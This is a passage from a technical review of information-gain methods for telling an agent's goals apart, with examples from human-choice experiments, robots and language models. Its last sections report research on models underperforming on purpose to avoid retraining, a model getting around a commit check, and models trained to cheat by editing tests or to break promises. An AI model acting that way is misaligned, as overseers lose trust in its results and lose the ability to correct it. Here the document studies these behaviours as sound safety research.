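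If the experimenter cares only about the goal, the personalities and skills are nuisance parameters, and $p(y \mid g,t)$ is an average over them. Sampling error in that average biases the estimate downward, so the total error can be positive or negative. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) scores experiments by joint information about models and their parameters. As with $\beta$, a joint score would also reward tests that reveal only the nuisance parameter, here the imitation's personality.

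### Training a classifier

A classifier needs only answers, not their probabilities. The experimenter simulates many answers under each goal, labels each with the goal that produced it, and trains a classifier $q(g \mid y)$ to recover the label. Its loss gives a lower bound on EIG. To see why, write EIG as

$$\mathrm{EIG}(t)=H(P)-\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(g \mid y,t)\big],$$

where the average is over simulated pairs of goals and answers. Replacing the true posterior with the classifier's can only raise the loss:

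$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(g \mid y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(g \mid y,t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_y\,D\big(P(\cdot \mid y,t)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid y)\big).$$

The last term is an average KL divergence, which is never negative, so

$$\mathrm{EIG}(t)\ \ge\ H(P)-\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(g \mid y)\big].$$

With two equally probable goals, a loss of 0.62 nats shows that the test provides at least 0.693 − 0.62 = 0.073 nats of information. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019) introduced this bound to experimental design in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*. They recommend approximating whichever is simpler, the distribution over hypotheses or the distribution over outcomes. When the list of goals is short and the answers are long, the distribution over goals is simpler, which favors the classifier.

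The experimenter must measure the loss on answers that the classifier did not see in training. A classifier that memorizes its training answers has almost no loss on them, so even the worthless test 1 would appear to provide the full 0.693 nats. On new answers, the estimate is too low on average, and it can be far too low if the classifier is overconfident. Suppose the classifier picks the right goal 70% of the time but always assigns 99% probability to its pick. Its loss is 1.39 nats and the bound is −0.70 nats. If it assigned 70% instead, the bound would be 0.082 nats.

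In *Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification*, Hainy, Price and colleagues (2018) used decision trees and random forests to design experiments on epidemics and on bacteria inside immune cells. They warn that fast classifiers often give crude probabilities even when they name the right model, and they also scored designs by the share of wrong answers. For two equally probable goals, this error rate gives a safer bound on the EIG, which is at least $\log 2 - H(e)$ when the classifier is wrong with probability $e$. Here $H(e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $e$. Researchers have also run experiments on people using designs chosen with only simulated responses.

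The main drawback is that every candidate test needs its own set of simulated answers, and often a new classifier too. One can instead train one model to approximate the likelihood and another to approximate $m$, but Foster and colleagues show that the resulting score is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Computing $m$ by averaging the approximate likelihoods restores the lower bound, because Bayes' rule then turns them into a classifier.

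For longer lists of hypotheses or continuous unknowns, researchers use neural bounds on mutual information. InfoNCE trains a network to pick, from a batch of hypotheses, the one that produced a given answer. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) explains that the resulting estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. The NWJ bound has no such ceiling but varies a lot between samples when the true mutual information is large. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) describes a variant of InfoNCE that, with large batches, lies between NWJ and a tighter bound. Ten goals carry at most 2.303 nats, so an ordinary classifier over the whole list is simpler.

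### Comparing answers by meaning

Software can turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings, and then group similar embeddings into clusters. *CLAIM* (2026) uses clusters to choose clarifying questions. Several language models answer a user's request before and after a simulated clarification, and the method picks the question that most reduces the entropy of the clusters.

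Clustering takes little compute and needs no token probabilities. Grouping answers loses information, which lowers the score, but small samples raise it by more. With two goals, 50 answers per goal and 20 clusters of similar size, a test that cannot separate the goals still scores about 0.095 nats, more than the true score of any of the four tests. Clusters can also form around topic or tone, which may have nothing to do with the goals.

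Embedding distance, like the Wasserstein distance, measures how different the answers are, not how strongly they support a goal. *GuessingGame* (2025) turns relevance scores into beliefs by multiplying each candidate object's weight by $e^{\alpha r}$, where $r$ is the object's relevance to the latest answer. The strength of the evidence then depends on $\alpha$. If two candidates have relevance 1 and 0, the odds between them shift by a factor of about 2.7 when $\alpha=1$ and about 20 when $\alpha=3$. To use such a rule for goals, an experimenter would have to calibrate $\alpha$ on agents whose goals are known.

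### When the score measures style

Imitations can differ in writing style as well as in goals. Suppose the coin imitation begins 80% of its answers with "Sure" and the right-hand-end imitation begins 20% that way. Test 1 then scores 0.193 nats, more than twice as much as test 3, although the content of the answers gives no evidence about the goal. If the real agent happens to begin five answers with "Sure", the odds shift toward the coin by a factor of 1,024. Even an average difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token answer, which shifts the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

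This is the most serious weakness of imitations and of classifiers trained on them. Shuffling the goal labels doesn't reveal it, because the difference in style is a real difference between the simulated goals. Adding more simulated answers doesn't help either, but a few other checks can.

- Ask something that every goal should answer alike, such as the color of the walls. Any score clearly above zero must come from the imitations' style.
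- Have a separate model paraphrase every answer before scoring it. If the score collapses, most of it came from wording. If it survives, it may still come from length or from the details each imitation tends to mention. Paraphrasing can also remove real evidence, so a collapse doesn't prove that the test is useless.
- Build the imitations in two different ways, and score answers from one set with a classifier trained on the other. If the classifier has learned only the "Sure" habit and both new imitations say "Sure" half the time, the bound falls from 0.193 to −0.223 nats.

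For the last check, the two sets should share as little as possible. Two prompts for the same model are likely to produce the same stereotype of a coin-seeker. A better second set comes from a neutral model that has no assigned goal. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, turn objectives stated in words into scores from 0 to 1 by asking a language model to judge each response. They check these scores against the average of several judges, to reduce the bias of any one. If $r_g(y)$ is such a score for goal $g$ and $\pi_0$ is the neutral model, the experimenter can define

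$$p(y \mid g,t)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y \mid t)\,e^{\beta r_g(y)}.$$

The same model writes all the answers, and the goals only change their weights. For example, the neutral model might go for the coin half the time. If those answers score 1 for the coin and 0 for the right-hand end, and the others score the reverse, then with $\beta=0.85$ an agent pursues its own goal with probability 0.70 and the other with probability 0.30, as in test 2. The factor $\pi_0$ cancels when goals are compared, so no token probabilities are needed. This approach fails when the neutral model almost never gives the answers a goal would favor, and the result depends on the judge and on $\beta$.

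### BED-LLM and its successors

Most of the evidence on choosing questions this way comes from language models that question a user to find something out about them. Choudhury and colleagues' BED-LLM does this without extra training. At each turn, a language model proposes possible targets, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, and gives the rest equal weight. It then proposes several multiple-choice questions, estimates how each target would answer them, and asks the question with the highest EIG. The filtering matters because models don't reliably take earlier answers into account. In one example, GPT-4o-mini still proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after being told that the person was male.

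Choudhury and colleagues tested it on 20 Questions with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. A second model, which knew the target, answered the questions. The table shows success rates averaged over the six questioner models.

| Way of choosing questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a good question | 35.8% | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| Split the possible targets most evenly | 74.5% | 52.2% | 39.7% |
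| Most unpredictable answer | 76.2% | 54.7% | 42.0% |
| EIG, from the model's stated beliefs about the target | 60.5% | 38.7% | 27.5% |
| EIG, without filtering the targets | 33.3% | 29.3% | 17.8% |
| BED-LLM | 85.5% | 74.3% | 52.3% |

BED-LLM beat the rule of choosing the question with the most unpredictable answer by 9 to 20 percentage points. The only difference is that BED-LLM subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the target were known, so the result supports separating policy randomness from information even when most questions have fairly clear answers. In a harder task, the model had five questions to learn a user's taste in films. BED-LLM's recommendations got the best ratings, but the rule without the subtraction did no better than simply asking the model for a question.

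Arnould and colleagues' system, CA-BED, also looks ahead through possible conversations. With yes-or-no questions, it solved 82.9% of 20 Questions games, compared with 57.7% for direct prompting and 60.4% for Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier method that eliminates a target after one wrong answer. Softening those eliminations raised the earlier method's score to 90.1%, so CA-BED's gain on this task probably came from tolerating wrong answers, not from its more detailed probabilities. In the murder mystery, CA-BED scored 46% and the softened version 33%. But when a stronger model read the transcripts afterwards, it identified the culprit in 94.9% of the directly prompted conversations and 43.0% of CA-BED's. Arnould and colleagues suggest this is because directly prompted models more often ask outright whether a guess is correct. An agent that hides its goal might not answer such a question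 truthfully.

Later systems use separate or specially trained models for the probabilities. Kriz and colleagues had GPT-5 estimate the chance of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each of 200 animals, and used these estimates to train a small model to ask questions. In their comparison, the small model beat BED-LLM in most categories and took 39 seconds per game instead of 2,376. Performance depended heavily on the list of hypotheses used in training. A version trained only on mammals did worse than the untrained model on other animals, because "Is it a mammal?" had never provided any information during training. It also did worse on mammals than a version trained on all kinds of animals.

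For biology experiments, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) combined a trained belief model with a simulator of outcomes. This extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model, although the top methods tied on one data set. In an online-shopping task, *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) asked a language model for the likelihood of each answer over a fixed list of products, which is similar to a fixed list of goals. Its questions were more informative and found the customer's preferred product more often.

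It is unclear how well these skills carry over to new tasks. Kriz and colleagues trained a model to guess diseases in a medical version of 20 Questions. In simulated consultations, its questions raised diagnostic accuracy from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties it had not trained on. Each figure comes from fewer than 100 cases, so chance could explain much of these gains. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained a model to copy an agent that maximizes EIG, but found no comparable transfer to tasks left out of training.

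### What these systems leave untested

In most of these studies, the answerer has been told the target or given a written profile to act out, and has no reason to mislead the questioner. A trained agent may be unable to describe its goal, or may conceal it, so the experimenter has to infer the goal from what the agent does across many situations. Also, only one target can be correct in 20 Questions, whereas an agent can want both the coin and the right-hand end. Choudhury and colleagues paired questioners with answerers from different model families, and BED-LLM kept its advantage. But both were still language models, and the answerers only answered factual questions or played a film fan, so this was a weak test of whether imitations match a trained agent.

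For goals, the most important case is a short list of hypotheses with free-text answers. BED-LLM's experiments cover the reverse case, with many possible targets and a few possible answers. Choudhury and colleagues argue that in the first case it may be better to ask a model directly for the probability of each goal given an answer. Their version of that approach did poorly in the table, but its hypotheses were names from an enormous set, so the result is little evidence of how the approach would do with a list of five goals.

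An experimenter who has a model read the answers should not score the test by the model's stated confidence. Suppose the model reads answers to test 1, which is worthless, and each time picks one of the two goals at random with 99% confidence. Calculating the score from those stated confidences gives 0.637 nats. Treating the model as a classifier and checking it against simulated answers gives a lower bound of −1.61 nats, which reveals that the model's confidence is unjustified.

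## Evidence from experiments on human choice

Psychologists and economists also have to choose between a few rival explanations of behavior that is partly random. Mosteller and Nogee's 1951 experiments suggested that people offered the same gamble on different occasions don't always make the same choice. Researchers have since used expected information gain (EIG) to decide which questions to ask people, a method called adaptive design optimization (ADO). *Better data with fewer participants and trials*, by Cavagnaro, Tang and colleagues, describes its aim as identifying a model and its parameters in as few steps as possible. *Adaptive Design Optimization*, by Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues, presented it in 2010 as a general way to distinguish between models in cognitive science.

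### One cycle

Suppose a person can choose between two gambles. Gamble A has a 50% chance of winning $10 and a 40% chance of losing $10. Gamble B has a 10% chance of each. Otherwise nothing happens. Under expected value theory, people compare average payoffs, which are $1 for A and $0 for B, so the person would choose A. Under prospect theory, losses weigh more than gains and people distort probabilities. With the parameters that Golovin and colleagues used in simulations, a loss counts 2.2 times as much as an equal gain, and a 10% chance counts as 12%. Gamble A is then worth −3.06 and B −1.15, so the person would choose B.

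1. Predict. A Boltzmann-type rule turns the differences in value into probabilities. The person chooses A with probability 0.73 under expected value theory and 0.13 under prospect theory.
2. Score. If the theories are equally probable, this question has an EIG of 0.201 nats. The experimenter scores every other available pair of gambles in the same way.
3. Run. The person answers the highest-scoring question.
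4. Update. If that question was this one and the person chose A, the probability of expected value theory rises from 0.50 to 0.85. Asking the same question again would now provide only 0.100 nats, and the experimenter rescores all the questions before choosing the next.

If a theory has parameters that vary from person to person, ADO averages over them, as an experimenter can with $\beta$, and updates the prior over them after every answer. Researchers can use the same cycle to measure a parameter instead of comparing theories. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* uses it to measure how strongly people prefer earlier rewards to later ones.

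### How people forget

*Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, by Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, compared three formulas for the probability of remembering a word after $t$ seconds: a power curve ($a(t+1)^{-b}$), an exponential curve ($ae^{-bt}$) and a hyperbolic curve ($a/(1+bt)$). Psychologists had struggled to tell them apart because all three can fit a steep early drop followed by slower forgetting.

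Participants studied lists of six words, then read other words aloud until it was time to recall the list. ADO picked three delays between 1 and 40 seconds for each participant, who studied nine lists at each delay. The researchers ran the experiment four times, with five new participants each time, and updated the probabilities after every participant. The first participant in each experiment had delays of 1, 7 and 12 seconds. The second had delays of 1, 11 and 36 seconds in experiment 2, but 1, 9 and 35 seconds in experiment 3, because the first participants had responded differently.

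| Experiment | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Experiments 2 and 4 favored the power curve. The other two were inconclusive, and Cavagnaro and colleagues suspect this was because participants differed. In experiment 3, the first participant's results favored the power curve and the second's favored the hyperbolic one, but the procedure combined them as if they came from one person. The researchers suggest testing the same person at every stage, which would also show whether a minority of people really forget along a different curve.

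The study had no comparison group with fixed delays, so we can't tell from it how many trials ADO saved. Sloman and colleagues compared ADO with a fixed schedule in simulations of 100 trials each. The fixed schedule used ten delays from 0 to 99 seconds, ten times each. With every kind of prior they tried, ADO estimated the power curve's parameters more accurately than the fixed schedule. But the fixed schedule with a correct prior usually did better than ADO with a badly wrong one, so a good prior can matter as much as a good choice of tests.

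### Risky choices

Choosing good questions matters especially in experiments on gambles, because most questions can't distinguish the rival theories. Prospect theory includes a curve that converts stated probabilities into the weights people give them, and researchers have proposed several shapes for it. In one comparison, two such curves predicted different choices for only 201 of 5,940 pairs of gambles, so a person who answered 30 randomly chosen questions would see about one pair that could distinguish the curves.

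*Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments* tested adaptive design optimization (ADO) in simulations with four theories: expected utility, weighted expected utility, and the original and cumulative versions of prospect theory. Psychologists later used ADO in an experiment to find which probability-weighting curve described each participant. No single curve fitted everyone. The two that most often fitted best were a two-parameter curve proposed by Drazen Prelec and one in which the log-odds of the weight rise linearly with the log-odds of the probability. When the researchers added pure guessing as a candidate explanation, its probability for one participant was 0.47.

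A simulation from the same work shows how much the results depend on the list of candidate models. ADO chose 30 questions to distinguish undistorted probabilities from the curve proposed by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The simulated person followed the Tversky–Kahneman curve but 25% of the time chose the opposite of what it predicted. The answers favored the correct curve when the list held only those two models. When the researchers reanalyzed the same answers with five models, the correct curve's probability rose only from 0.20 to 0.29. Cavagnaro and colleagues had warned that ADO's designs are optimal only for the listed models, and they recommend the method for confirming or rejecting a few strong candidates, not for exploration.

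Riedl (2018) and co-workers compared an optimized design for an economic game with experts' designs. According to *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments*, the experts had to set two features of the game so that the rival models' predictions would differ as much as possible. In both simulations and experiments with people, the experts' design cost more and provided less information than the optimized one. A simple reinforcement-learning model explained the players' behavior best. The associative-learning paper adds that optimization helps little when the data are very noisy under any design, or when a manual design already separates a few models almost perfectly.

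Some models of choice can simulate answers but have no usable formula for their probability. Dubey and colleagues cite work by Valentin and co-workers (2024) among the methods that handle such models with approximate inference and neural networks. They also cite it as an example of choosing conditions within a fixed behavioral task, whereas their own method is for choosing the whole environment.

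### Six ways of choosing questions

Golovin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of criteria. They simulated people who each followed one of four economic theories: expected value, prospect theory, constant relative risk aversion (in which extra money matters less to someone who already has more), or a theory in which a gamble's value depends on the mean, spread and skewness of its payoffs. In each question, the simulated person chose between two gambles with possible payoffs of −$10, $0 and $10.

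They compared random questions with five criteria. Information gain is EIG, uncertainty sampling is another name for maximum entropy sampling, and value of information is the expected fall in the chance of naming the wrong theory. Generalized binary search counts how much probability an answer should eliminate. Their own method, EffECXtive, is a fast approximation of edge cutting, and its score is

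$$\sum_y m(y\mid t)\sum_g P(g\mid y,t)^2-\sum_g P(g)^2.$$

The sum of squared probabilities rises as beliefs become more concentrated, so the score is the expected rise in concentration. For tests 1 to 4 of the coin and the right-hand end, the scores are 0, 0.080, 0.073 and 0.026. EffECXtive scores the worthless test at 0, as EIG does, but ranks test 2 above test 3.

In 1,000 simulations with known parameters, EffECXtive identified the true theory significantly more often than information gain, which did significantly better than random questions. The other three criteria did significantly worse than random questions. Golovin and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of questions but describe the differences only in words, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

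The earlier pair of gambles suggests why three criteria failed. The table compares it with a pair that is worthless as a test because both theories predict a 50-50 choice.

| Criterion | Gambles A and B, before any answer | Gambles A and B, after one choice of A | Toss-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.201 | 0.100 | 0 |
| EffECXtive | 0.185 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.683 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
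| Value of information | 0.301 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalized binary search | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling selects the toss-up question. Value of information works for the first question but assigns no value to repeating a test, such as running test 2 a second time. Generalized binary search gives every test a score of zero, because a person who chooses partly at random could give any answer under any theory, so no answer can rule a theory out. A version that ignored this randomness would give positive scores, but it would eliminate theories because of a single mistaken answer.

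EffECXtive's lead over information gain disappeared when the parameters were uncertain, even though the uncertainty was small. The weight on losses, for example, ranged only from 2.1 to 2.3. In 500 simulations, both methods did significantly better than random questions, and information gain did marginally better than EffECXtive. Golovin and colleagues explain that overlapping predictions may have made the theories harder to identify, and that the uncertainty violated some of EffECXtive's assumptions.

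Golovin and colleagues then gave 11 people 30 questions each and paid them according to one randomly chosen answer. Expected value fitted seven people best, prospect theory two, and the remaining theories one each. EffECXtive chose all the questions, so the experiment doesn't show that it works better on people than information gain does. Golovin and colleagues acknowledge that the group was also too small to support general claims about how people choose.

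The result may also depend on the kind of question. In six large data sets, when people chose between simple gambles, prospect theory fitted some of them and mean–variance–skewness theory fitted others. With more complex gambles, prospect theory fitted everyone when the experimenter described the probabilities, but mean–variance–skewness theory fitted everyone when people learned the probabilities from experience. An agent's apparent goal could likewise change with the type of level.

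### When the noise formula is wrong

Adaptive design optimization (ADO) needs a formula for how randomly people choose, and a wrong formula can lead it to choose poor questions. If an experimenter assumes that people choose against their preference 25% of the time on every question, any pair of gambles on which the two theories disagree appears to provide 0.131 nats of information. But if people's choices follow a Boltzmann rule, a pair provides only 0.001 nats when one theory favors the first gamble by 0.1 units and the other favors the second by 0.1 units.

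A wrong formula can also favor the wrong theory, just as a wrong $\beta$ can favor the wrong goal. Suppose a person follows prospect theory but is only a tenth as sensitive to differences in value as the experimenter assumes. This person chooses gamble A over B 45% of the time. The experimenter expects 73% under expected value theory and 13% under prospect theory, so any rate above about 40% favors expected value theory. After about 32 choices, the experimenter would typically be 99% sure of the wrong theory.

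Cavagnaro and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own method, ADO. If people's behavior varies more than the models predict, extreme results can look like evidence for the wrong model. A fixed set of questions has the same problem if the experimenter analyzes the answers with the same formula. But a fixed set may include easy questions, for which every theory predicts the same answer, and frequent mistakes on those would show that the formula is wrong. ADO rarely selects such questions because they are not expected to help distinguish the theories.

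Experimenters can answer this criticism in several ways. Cavagnaro and colleagues checked the scatter in their data and found it consistent with the noise they had assumed. An experimenter can also add a guessing model to the list, as in the weighting-curve experiment, or treat the person's sensitivity as unknown. In the example above, allowing for a sensitivity ten times lower under either theory would lead to the right answer, but only after about 430 choices between A and B, far more than most people would tolerate.

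Another defense is that adaptive testing can correct a wrong prior faster than a fixed plan. In Sloman and colleagues' simulated ability tests with 31 questions, ADO with a wrong prior ended up more accurate than a fixed test with the right one. In that task, a person's ability fully determined the probability of each answer. The reverse happened in their comparison of memory models, described earlier, because those models had unknown parameters. Cavagnaro, a co-author of the Sloman study, had argued when reporting the earlier memory experiments that data would quickly override all but the most extreme priors.

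Neither result applies when the noise formula is wrong, because then no parameter values describe the person correctly. Sloman and colleagues cite earlier work in which completely random questions gave better estimates than ADO in such cases.

The distinction also applies to goals. If each goal on the list correctly determines the agent's action probabilities, a wrong prior over the goals is like a wrong prior over ability, and adaptive testing should still help. If the agent's competence is unknown, the problem is closer to comparing theories with unknown parameters, and calibration tests become more useful.

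### From people to trained agents

Uncertainty sampling is likely to fail for agents too, as test 1 showed. The case for subtracting policy randomness is therefore stronger than the case for choosing EffECXtive over EIG, which depended on whether the simulated parameters were known.

Agents are in some ways easier to test than people, who get tired, learn from earlier questions and remember their answers. An experimenter can restart a trained agent from the same state for every run, provided its weights and memory don't change. The experimenter may also be able to run hundreds of repetitions to learn how noisy the agent's choices are before relying on an adaptive design. Saving a few trials matters less than it does with people, unless each run is slow or each new level takes a lot of work to build.

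Testing a single agent also avoids the pooling problem in the memory experiments, but a conclusion about that agent may not apply to another. Two agents from separate training runs are like two participants, and each may have learned a different goal.

The noise formulas are harder to transfer. Cavagnaro and colleagues based their priors on data from people who had done a similar memory task, but an experimenter with a new kind of agent may have no comparable data. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that people's strategic reasoning varies with the environment, so even a well-measured noise level may not hold in a different task. For example, an agent that is reliable in short levels might be erratic in long ones.

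Most of these studies also compared only two to five theories, which came from decades of earlier research. A trained agent's possible goals are more varied, and nobody has a comparable record of which ones are plausible. The 0.29 result is a reason to rescore old tests with a longer list of goals before trusting a conclusion reached with a short one.

The researchers who ran the gambling experiments knew that participants wanted money, and asked how they weighed gains, losses and probabilities. An experimenter testing a trained agent doesn't know what counts as a gain for it. The researchers also paid participants for a randomly chosen answer, which gave them a reason to take every question seriously. An experimenter can't offer an agent a similar incentive without knowing what it wants.

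## Evidence from goal inference in robots and language models

A robot that helps a person with a task has to infer what the person wants from a few ambiguous actions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, simulated a robot and a person who take turns preparing one of 30 meals. The robot has the list of recipes but isn't told which one the person has in mind. Many recipes begin with the same steps, so the robot tries to create situations where the person's next action will reveal the goal.

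### A robot that has to guess the recipe

For each goal, the robot has a set of policies the person might follow, such as adding the ingredients in different orders. It averages them into a single predicted action distribution, $\bar\pi_g$. The disagreement score for a situation $s$ after a history of actions $H$ is

$$M(s,H)=\sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_i(\cdot\mid s,H),\,\bar\pi_j(\cdot\mid s,H)\big),$$

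where $D$ is any symmetric divergence, such as total variation. This is the template for the classical criteria with the same weight on every pair of goals.

Unlike expected information gain (EIG), the score doesn't depend on how probable each goal is. With 30 recipes there are 435 pairs, and all keep their full weight even when only two stews remain plausible. Ghose and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a robot that maximizes information gain may concentrate on whatever it is currently unsure about, even if doing so is unlikely to reveal the true goal.

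They compared four methods on all 30 recipes, with three trials each. A meal takes 18.7 steps on average if nobody makes a mistake.

| Method | Extra steps per meal |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.70 |
| Information gain | 7.02 |
| Disagreement without history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian updating without seeking information | 11.0 |

The full method beats information gain by a wide margin, but this doesn't show that disagreement is the better criterion, because the robot also has to help with the cooking and the methods score that help differently. The full method favors actions that suit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon, while the information-gain method favors actions that suit the most likely recipe. Early in a meal that recipe is often wrong, so the information-gain robot fetches useless ingredients, which count as extra steps no matter how well it chooses informative situations.

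In the kitchen, the full method compares the goal probabilities implied by the actions so far with those implied by a possible future, and searches for futures that would change them most. This is closer to information gain than to pairwise disagreement, and the method doesn't use the pairwise score here either.

When Ghose and colleagues removed one part of the full method at a time, the robot predicted the recipe well using only the preference for general actions, but it wasted steps. It wasted fewer steps using only the belief-change term, but predicted the recipe poorly. The preference for general actions therefore seems to account for much of the method's ability to infer the recipe. If the robot fetches everything the recipes have in common, the person is left with the steps that distinguish them.

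The researchers also ran two demonstrations on a real robot, with one of themselves as the cook. The full method took one extra step in one demonstration and three in the other, while the other methods took seven to ten. These runs have the same problem as the simulations. A fair comparison of the criteria would change only the measure of informativeness and keep the task term, the lookahead and the belief model the same.

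### Confusion or self-preservation

Researchers who study the motives of language models also look for situations in which rival explanations predict different behavior, but they usually choose these situations by judgment. In *Model Incrimination* (2026), the investigator reads the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses, then changes the environment to test them. Nobody knows the true motive, so the standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

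Gerson and Aditya, researchers in the MATS training program, applied this approach to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In their experiment, a model about to take an arithmetic test reads that it is being evaluated for deployment. It then finds a document stating that any model scoring above 50% will not be deployed and will be trained further to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, although it can score nearly 100%.

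Either self-preservation or confusion would explain this. R1's reasoning often quoted the sentence "We want to determine whether you can be deployed" and concluded that the user wanted a low score. Gerson and Aditya therefore made two versions of the test with clearer instructions. Both dropped the mention of deployment from the prompt and lengthened the document. One added a note telling models to ignore the section on consequences. The other moved that section to a change log, which said that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it.

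The consequences of a high score were the same in both versions, so a model that underperformed to protect itself should have kept doing so. Instead, the rate fell to 6.5% in the first version and 4.2% in the second. For OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6% to 0%. But the wording of the clarification mattered. When the researchers kept the original text and added only that they wanted to measure the model's maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs.

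A researcher who had worked on earlier sandbagging tests of o3 objected to the conclusion about that model, arguing that some change to the instructions can probably make almost any misbehavior disappear and that models are good at persuading themselves that the user wanted what they did. The earlier tests had also varied the prompt and the consequences separately. Under many prompts that did not mention deployment, o3 still underperformed when a high score would lead to retraining or prevent deployment, but not when the consequences were unrelated to its own future.

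One author replied that they had not searched for a change that would remove the behavior. They had designed both versions for R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, and neither version told the model not to underperform. But the author withdrew the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behavior, and accepted the results from prompts without the deployment sentence as an answer to one of the main counterarguments. The conclusion about R1 is better supported, although nobody has reported varying the prompt and the consequences separately for R1.

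### Predictions that do and do not separate motives

*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* (2026) describes a later case from the same line of research. Moonshot's model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a file to a software library, but a check blocked the commit because the library already contained errors. In 13% of runs, the model found a way around the check instead of fixing the errors. The investigators suspected that the model preferred less work, and correctly predicted that workarounds would become rarer when there were fewer errors to fix.

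That result is weaker evidence than it looks. A library with fewer errors is also easier to repair, so limited ability would produce the same trend. A second prediction was more useful. If the model sincerely believed the errors could stay, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation from outside, but it never did. The investigators also let the model choose how thoroughly a reviewer would check its work. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating, which counts against an intention to deceive. According to the post, however, the model may have recognized the test or misunderstood it.

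A model can also have several motives at once. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors on behalf of a company whose main client uses its product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this use in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35%, and only removing several possible reasons together brought it close to zero. The rate also depended on the recipient, at 88% for emails to the company's board but 11% for those to landlords. A list of hypotheses that each name a single motive would describe this model badly. An experimenter could add combinations of motives to the list, but would then have to specify more predictions.

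### Opposing beliefs about the grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a more systematic method. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. These usually call for the same behavior during training, so the researchers change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that describe the grader's preferences.

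Stating the preferences in a prompt is easier but less reliable, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. One model appeared loyal to the users but sided with them because it expected the graders to reward that.

A single new belief isn't enough either. Suppose the documents say that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, to ordinary for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, there are three explanations:

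- It wants to satisfy the grader.
- It infers that users must want comprehensions too, and wants to satisfy them.
- The documents have simply made comprehensions more salient.

The second explanation proved to be a real problem in an early experiment. The researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

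The solution is to teach the model two opposing beliefs. In one copy, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another authority $D$, such as the users, prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy's code has feature $f$, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. A habit of writing comprehensions raises both rates, so its effect largely cancels out. The effect of salience also largely cancels out if the documents cover the two styles equally. The researchers usually replace each rate with its log-odds, $\log[R/(1-R)]$, because a rate close to 0 or 1 has little room to move.

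To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps pointed to the right authority for all three. But on three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader when the two conflicted. They point out that the original model already favored the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. This may explain the result, but an investigator who didn't know how the model had been trained would have named the wrong authority. Changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its sign, since training did move this model toward the users.

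A second check used models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected this model less deeply. Cheating on tests does not prove that a model has a general goal of pleasing graders, so these models are a less certain standard than the three with assigned loyalties.

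The researchers also used the method to find a change during o3's training. They took checkpoints from a run without safety training and taught them that the grader valued either finishing the task or honesty, and that OpenAI's leadership valued the other. They then gave each checkpoint a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader valued finishing | Broke the promise when the grader valued honesty | Gap in log-odds |
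|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because both discussed honesty at length. If the experiment had used only one set, that effect would have looked like a response to the grader.

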